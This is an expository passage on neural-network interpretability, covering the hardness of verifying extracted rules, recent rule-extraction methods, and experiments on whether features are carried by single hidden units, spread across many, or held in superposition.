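A program can easily check a rule for one unit by assuming the worst case for the inputs the rule doesn't mention. For "A and B and not D" in the five-input example, the worst case is that C and E are both off. The net input is still 12.1 − 9 = 3.1, so the rule holds.

Checking a rule for a whole network is much harder, because the worst cases for two hidden units may be impossible to combine. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the problem is co-NP-complete for networks that use only on/off units with weights of −1, 0 or 1, and for networks of ReLU units, which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The result covers both ordinary if–then rules and M-of-N rules.

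When checking a rule is co-NP-complete, a single counterexample can disprove a false rule, but no known method can confirm every true rule without the time growing explosively with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. For ReLU networks, Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to decide whether a formula has a solution, which is a famously difficult problem.

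The result is about the worst case, so many networks may still be easy to check. It also doesn't cover logistic units. To include them, one would first have to decide how precisely to calculate the exponential function.

Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Sebastian Thrun had worked on the problem in the 1990s. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, he gives each unit an interval of permitted activities, then repeatedly narrows the intervals using the network's weights. To test a rule, one can set the intervals to match its conditions and the opposite of its conclusion. If no set of activities fits all the intervals, the rule must be true. The method allows intermediate activities and does not require names for the hidden units. But separate intervals ignore relations between units, so the method may fail to prove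 a true rule.

### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Rules extracted by recent decompositional methods come fairly close to the accuracy of the networks they describe, at least for small networks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports results for five networks, each with one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units. The networks were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate and the rules 92.6% to 94%. For comparison, the paper gives 91.8% for the rules that ECLAIRE, a decompositional method from 2021, extracted from a network with three hidden layers.

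Similar accuracy is not a reliable sign of high fidelity, though the comparison treats it as one. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the network is right on 96.3% of examples and the rules on 94%. The two agree on 97.7% of examples if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, but on only 90.3% if none of their mistakes overlap.

*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) extracts rules from each layer of a deeper network. For each class, it selects the neurons whose activity best separates that class from the others, sets a threshold for each neuron, and joins the resulting conditions with "and" and "or". It reports that the best rule for each class describes every layer's behaviour well. However, the conditions have the form "neuron 212 is above 0.7", so they predict the network's answer without identifying what any neuron detects. They are also based on recorded activities, so they do not show how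 the incoming weights produce those activities.

*J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from large language models trained to classify text, and keeps the rules short by using only 16 variables. Rules based on readings from a single layer matched the model's answers on 83.0% of new examples in a sentiment task, 87.7% for film reviews and 89.0% for toxic language. Adding nine more layers changed these figures by less than two percentage points. This is a stricter test than Towell and Shavlik's because the examples were held back from rule extraction.

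Other researchers have returned to KBANN's idea of giving units a meaning in advance. In *BIRDNet* (2026), each unit in the first hidden layer stands for one implication between two features. A program finds these implications in the training data before building the network. *BIRDNet* then measures how well each active unit predicts a class. One of its measures is lift, the probability of the class when the unit is active divided by the probability of the class overall. If 90% of patients are healthy, a unit that activates at random would correctly predict health 90% of the time, but its lift would be 1, which shows that it provides no information.

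*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses units that can correspond exactly to logical formulas. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values range from 0 to 1, and one form of "and" is max(0, a + b − 1). A unit with two weights of 1, a bias of −1 and a cut-off at zero computes exactly this, so activities between 0 and 1 can be read as truth values. If every unit meets the required conditions, the extracted formula describes the network exactly. Otherwise the method finds an approximate formula and measures how close it is.

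*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* contrasts this with extraction after training, which it says leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That claim is too strong for networks whose units are either on or off, because the rules found by a complete subset search would reproduce them exactly. The gap appears when researchers shorten the list of rules so that a person can read it, or round intermediate activities to 0 and 1.

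## Why some features fall on one unit and others are spread over many

A rule for one hidden unit explains little unless that unit represents a describable feature, which training doesn't guarantee. A network can give the same answers while representing the feature as a pattern over several units. For one kind of hidden layer, it is easy to prove that both arrangements can perform the task equally well.

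### Mixing two units without changing the answers

Suppose a zoo's network has two hidden units that pass on their net input unchanged. One has an activity of 1 for animals that swim, and the other has an activity of 1 for animals that fly. The "swims" unit connects to a pond output with a weight of 2, and the "flies" unit connects to a roof output with a weight of 3.

Another network could replace these units with their sum and their difference:

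| Animal | Swims | Flies | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eagle | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Duck | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Camel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outgoing weights can undo the mixing, because half of (sum + difference) is "swims" and half of (sum − difference) is "flies". The weights to the pond output become 1 and 1, and those to the roof output become 1.5 and −1.5. A duck still gets 2 for the pond and 3 for the roof, and the outputs for the other animals are also unchanged.

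The general argument takes one line. Write the hidden activities as a list h, the outgoing weights as a matrix V, and the mixing as a matrix M, here with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). If M has an inverse, the new network has activities Mh and outgoing weights VM⁻¹, and

VM⁻¹ × Mh = Vh

A mixing fails only if it loses information. If both new units computed the sum, for example, no choice of outgoing weights could produce different outputs for a penguin and an eagle. Infinitely many other mixings work, so the task gives no reason to expect a "swims" unit.

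The mixed units are hard to name even though the layer has one unit for each feature. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic (respond to several unrelated things) without the layer storing more features than it has neurons. A unit with no clear name is therefore weak evidence that the network had too few units for its features.

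### What can break the tie

Mixing features across nonlinear units can prevent a network from producing the right outputs. With ReLU units, which output 0 whenever their net input is negative, the difference unit gives 0 for the eagle instead of −1. The eagle's activities are then (1, 0) and the duck's are (2, 0). The roof output should be 3 for the eagle and the duck and 0 for the camel, but any weights that give the right outputs for the eagle and the camel give 6 for the duck.

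This works only if the units use the bent part of the curve. A bias of 1 on the difference unit would raise its four values to 2, 0, 1 and 1. None of them is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the next layer can again undo the mixing. Logistic units behave similarly when their net inputs stay small. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the logistic curve differs from a straight line by less than 0.003.

Penalties on the weights can also favor one version over the other, depending on what they measure. The table compares the zoo network with a mixed version, assuming that two inputs supply "swims" and "flies" directly. The mixed version divides the sum and the difference by √2, so the mixing only rotates and reflects.

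| Measured over all weights | One feature per unit | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 15 | 15 |
| Sum of sizes | 7 | 9.9 |
| Number that are not zero | 4 | 8 |

Ordinary weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so it favours neither putting a feature on one unit nor spreading it over many. A penalty on the weights' absolute values favours one feature per unit, as does sparse-weight training, which forces most weights to be exactly zero.

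However, fewer weights don't always make units easier to name. The two-unit symmetry detector has 14 weights, 12 incoming and two outgoing. A more readable network would use six hidden units, each with a simple job such as detecting that "input 1 is on and input 6 is off". Each unit would need two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the network would have 18. A limit on the total number of weights would therefore favour the two-unit network, whose units are hard to name. Limiting each hidden unit to two incoming weights would rule out that network.

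Training can also penalise units for being active. If one animal in ten swims and one in ten flies, independently of each other, separate units for swimming and flying have an average of 0.20 non-zero activities per animal. Units for the sum and difference of the two properties have 0.37, so the penalty favours separate units. But if the same animals always swim and fly, the difference is always zero and a single unit can represent both properties, so the penalty favours merging two features that a person would name separately.

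### The 1986 case for sharing units

The chapter on distributed representations by Hinton and colleagues gives reasons to expect sharing even when units are nonlinear. Their example of coarse coding, in which each unit covers a broad zone of possible positions, rests on a short geometric argument. As a dot moves in a straight line, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. Accuracy therefore depends on how many zones the line passes through. For n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions,

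accuracy ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

If each unit has its own small zone with no overlap, accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of dimensions. Doubling the accuracy in six dimensions then takes 64 times as many units, while coarse coding needs only twice as many.

Rarely active units also carry little information. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This comes to 1 bit if the unit is on half the time and 0.08 bits if it is on 1% of the time.

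In coarse coding, nearby features turn on nearly the same units, so they tend to have similar effects on the next layer. Hinton and colleagues therefore concluded that coarse coding is useful only when the effect a feature should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have. This condition usually holds for position, but it does not hold for the link between a word's spelling and its meaning, since "cat" and "cot" look alike and have unrelated meanings.

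They showed that shared units can handle even this case. Suppose each hidden unit comes on for a whole set of words and excites every element of meaning that belongs to any of them. An element turns on only if all the active hidden units excite it. If u hidden units are active for each word, each serves w words, and a proportion p of words have a given element, the chance of turning on that element by mistake is

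f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

With ten active units that serve 20 words each, f is about 0.000000025 when 1% of words share the element and about 0.86 when 20% do. This calculation leaves out any fine-tuning of the weights.

A trained network did much better than the formula suggests. It had 30 input units for letters, 20 hidden units and 30 units for elements of meaning, and each element belonged to a word's meaning with probability 0.2. After long training on 20 words, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Connections among the meaning units helped correct mistakes. Removing one hidden unit typically caused a few more errors on several words instead of the loss of a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

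In another experiment, which did not require interpreting individual units, Hinton and colleagues added noise to all the hidden units' connections, cutting accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on most of the words. Accuracy on the words they left out also improved considerably, even though spellings and meanings were paired at random. Hinton and colleagues called this a sign of distributed representation, because retraining on some words repaired weights that the other words also used. If each word had its own unit, retraining on some words would not have improved the others.

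In his 1989 survey, Hinton described the outcome of learning as "a numerical solution" to the problem of whether to use local or distributed representations. Hanson and Burr's *What connectionist models learn* (1990) took a similar view. It argued that distributed representations are not what makes these networks unique, and analysed several large networks to study how learning and representation interact. On this view, experiments are needed to find out whether features fall on single units.

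### Holding several words at once

Some of the clearest experiments on this question came much later. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), by Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis, studied networks that have to keep several words active in the same hidden layer. Distributed codes can make such combinations ambiguous. Suppose four items have these codes over four units:

| Item | Code |
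|---|---|
| A | 1100 |
| B | 0011 |
| C | 1010 |
| D | 0101 |

Each item has its own code, but A and B together give 1111, and so do C and D. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe, and it cannot occur if each item has its own unit.

The 2014 networks learned units that responded to single letters or single words, and more of these units appeared as the networks held more words at once. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) reports that one of the 200 hidden units responded selectively to the word "cot".

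A follow-up study tested the need to hold several words separately from the size of the vocabulary. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) built words from three parts with ten choices each, giving 1,000 possible words. Each choice had its own input unit and its own output unit. Bowers and colleagues call these choices letters, although some are pairs such as "ea". The 200 hidden units were connected to one another so that the network could hold a list of words and then repeat it in order.

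The network was trained on 30 or 300 words, one at a time or in lists of up to nine. For the lists, training continued until the network could recall six familiar words about half the time. This took 3 million trials with 30 words and 15 million with 300.

A unit's selectivity for a letter was defined as its lowest activity for any word containing that letter minus its highest activity for any word without it. A perfect detector scores 1. Every unit was tested on all 1,000 words.

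| Training | Units with selectivity above 0.5 | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 0 | 81% |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | 0 | almost none |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | 14 | nearly as good as for familiar words |

Five repetitions gave the same result, with an average of 12.4 selective units in the last condition and none in the others. Bowers and colleagues attribute the difference between the two list conditions to the number of guesses that fit an ambiguous pattern. If order is ignored, 30 words allow about 590,000 lists of six, while 300 words allow about 960 billion. The network could resolve ambiguity in the small vocabulary by favouring familiar words, which made new words almost impossible to recall, but this strategy was not enough for the large vocabulary.

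The results support the claim that holding several items at once encourages selective units. They don't show that new words require such units, since the network trained on 300 single words recalled every new word without any. The letter detectors were also easier to form, because a hidden unit can detect K just by having a large weight from the K input, whereas the "cot" unit must combine three letters.

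Training difficulty could be another explanation, because the networks with selective units also needed the most training. Bowers and colleagues tested this by training smaller networks on single words from the large vocabulary:

| Hidden units | Recall of new words | Training trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.1 million |
| 50 | 96.7% | 0.2 million |
| 25 | 88.3% | 0.7 million |
| 10 | 83.9% | 10 million |

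Narrowing the layer made the task much harder but produced no selective units. The two smallest networks had too few units to give each of the 30 letters its own, so their results are less informative about training difficulty. They do show that a narrow layer does not by itself make units easier to name.

Selective units can also form in networks that don't have to hold several items at once. Bowers describes a network that learned to identify people from photographs, one at a time, in which 16 out of 500 units each responded to a single person. Networks that learned random pairings of on/off patterns had distributed codes. The two tasks differed in several ways, including whether the inputs were on/off and whether many inputs shared an answer, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the selective units to form.

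### Selective units that the network can do without

Bowers and colleagues then removed the selective units one at a time. If a unit carries the letter K, removing it should make the network fail on words with K but not on others. Removal hardly affected the other words, but the network failed on only 25%, on average, of the words that contained the unit's letter.

| Unit's letter | Selectivity | Words with that letter that failed after removal |
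|---|---|---|
| i | 0.99 | 0% |
| i | 0.42 | 100% |
| x | 0.86 | 0% |
| k | 0.73 | 33% |
| f | 0.36 | 81% |

The network could do without its nearly perfect "i" detector but needed a much less selective one. The published figures suggest that this was part of a wider pattern. Removing a unit with selectivity of 0.5 or more caused an average of 16% of the relevant words to fail, compared with 33% for units that scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Some removals had no effect because other units detected the same letter. That can't explain the result for "x", which had only one selective unit, so the network must also have represented that letter in a less readable way.

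Four other units were less active for one letter than for any other. Removing the one that scored −0.45 for "o" made the network fail on every word without an "o". Bowers and colleagues therefore called it an "anything-but" unit and did not count it as a detector for "o".

### Does a selective unit make the code local?

Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, objected to an earlier article in which Bowers argued that selective neurons support local representations. Several of their objections also apply to the network experiments, which came later.

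Hinton pointed out in 1989 that "local" and "distributed" are relative terms. A unit that detects the letter "k" is a local code for that letter, but the layer it belongs to is a distributed code for words, because each word contains three letters and each letter appears in 100 of the 1,000 words. The letter detectors in the 2015 network are therefore compatible with the distributed codes for words that Hinton and colleagues had in mind.

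Plaut and McClelland also distinguished a unit's activity from the knowledge in its connections. In a model of reading with one unit per word, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", so that unit's activity can look like part of a distributed code. But removing the "time" unit removes the model's knowledge that "time" is a word. By this removal test, the weaker "i" detector in the 2015 network was local, while the nearly perfect one was not.

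Bowers later used similar evidence to defend local codes. In a model with a separate unit for each of about 30,000 words, each unit responded to about 50 words. A neuron that responds to dozens of things could therefore still be dedicated to one of them, rather than being part of a distributed code. But this also supports Plaut and McClelland's point that activity alone can't show whether a code is local or distributed.

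Plaut and McClelland's other objections have less force against the small networks. One is that a neuron that responds to only one of 27 faces might also respond to a face nobody tested, but Bowers and colleagues tested their network on every possible word. Plaut and McClelland also asked which things would get their own units. People recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before, and toast varies by bread, browning and topping, so any choice of units would miss distinctions that sometimes matter. This is less of a problem for the word network because the experimenters had already fixed the 30 letters.

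Plaut and McClelland argue that the code depends on the task. They expected many hidden units to be active when similar inputs need similar outputs, and fewer when similar inputs don't, because sharing units would then cause interference. But sparse activity and selectivity are different properties. In the list-learning networks, a typical word activated 20% of the hidden units above 0.5 with the small vocabulary and 14% with the large one. Despite this modest drop, the number of selective units rose from zero to 14 units.

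### More features than units

A layer can also store more features than it has units, which researchers now call superposition. (The superposition catastrophe is a different problem, which arises when several items are active at once.) In the simplest case, one hidden unit stores two features, with an activity of +1 for "swims" and −1 for "flies". One ReLU output responds to positive activity and the other to negative activity.

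Both answers are right unless an animal has both features. In that case the unit's activity is 0 and both answers are wrong. The alternative is to give the unit to "swims" and always output the average for "flies". If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the average squared errors are:

| Probability of each feature | Both features share the unit: 2p² | The unit carries one feature: p(1 − p) |
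|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Sharing hidden units works better when features are rare than when they are common. Small networks trained to pass five features through two hidden dimensions kept only the two most important features when features were common, but stored more than two when features were rare.

This condition resembles the one Hinton and colleagues gave for coarse coding, which works only when few features are present at once. The condition also fits the 2014 result that units became more selective as networks had to hold more words. But a shortage of units can't explain the shared codes in the single-word networks, which had up to 200 hidden units for 30 letters.

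### Looking for directions instead of units

If a feature is spread over a combination of units, a researcher can look for that combination. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the combinations of hidden units along which activity varies most. It gives the same result however one rotates the layer, so it doesn't depend on any single unit having a meaning.

Bullinaria tried this on his 300-unit reading network. The first three combinations accounted for only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variation. With 30 hidden units, the figures rose to 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%, still far too little for a plot in two or three dimensions to show what the network was doing. The plots separated vowels from consonants but put "give" among words with a long "i", although the network pronounced it correctly. Bullinaria pointed out that the method ignores the outgoing weights, so it treats variation that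 affects the network's output the same as variation that doesn't.

Searching for a direction that matches a chosen label is riskier. Bullinaria looked for the direction, or combination of units, that best separates words with a long "i" from words with a short one. The method separated 160 examples perfectly, but it did the same when he assigned them to the two groups at random, because 300 units can fit any labels for so few examples. With all 511 examples, the score was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, where 1 is perfect. Even then, the direction misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly.

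An arbitrary label is harder to match with a single unit than with a direction (a mixture of units), because there are only 300 units but unlimited directions. Evidence that a direction represents a named feature therefore needs a comparison with random labels and a test on new inputs.

### Which conditions held in the 1980s

Most of the small backpropagation networks had logistic hidden units. The exact mixing described in the rotation argument is still possible in encoders and the family-trees network, because they turn on only one input at a time in each group. Each person in the family-trees network has a separate weight to each hidden unit, so these weights can produce any activity between 0 and 1 for that person.

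Suppose one hidden unit encodes nationality and another encodes branch. Let a₁ and a₂ be their activities. A network could replace them with (a₁ + a₂)/2 and (a₁ − a₂ + 1)/2, which always lie between 0 and 1:

| Person | Nationality unit | Branch unit | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, first branch | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| English, second branch | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
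| Italian, first branch | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Italian, second branch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The next layer receives only a weighted sum of these activities, so new outgoing weights and biases can undo the mixing exactly. The logistic curve alone therefore can't explain why nationality was represented mainly by one unit in Hinton's network.

Weight decay doesn't clearly explain it either. An activity of 0.98 or 0.02 takes a net input of about 4 or −4, while 0.50 takes 0. If the biases are zero, mixing the features halves the sum of the squared incoming weights for the 24 people, from 768 to 384. Mixing also doubles the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The two units feed 12 central units each, so they have 24 outgoing weights in total. Weight decay therefore favours separate features only if the outgoing weights have an average square above 16, which means typical sizes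 above 4.

This calculation treats both features as fully on or off and ignores the network's other units. A proper test would be to train the network many times with and without weight decay and measure how well the best single unit predicts each feature. Melz compared only whole patterns of activity, and the rebuilt network differed from the original in other ways besides lacking weight decay, so the effect of weight decay on single units remains untested.

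In the XOR, symmetry and T–C networks, several inputs can be on together and different examples share the same weights, so a hidden unit's activities can't take arbitrary values. The logistic function then makes most mixings of the units' activities impossible to undo. Individual units therefore matter more, but this doesn't make them easier to label, as the two-unit symmetry detector shows.

NETtalk had no penalty on activity, yet only about a fifth of its hidden units were highly active for any given letter, and few responded to features that were easy to name. One could measure how selective the units are for vowels, individual letters and sounds, and do the same for random mixtures of their activities. If the mixtures scored as well as the units, the vowel unit would be no more special than other directions in the layer. If the units scored much higher, training would have concentrated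 features on single units.
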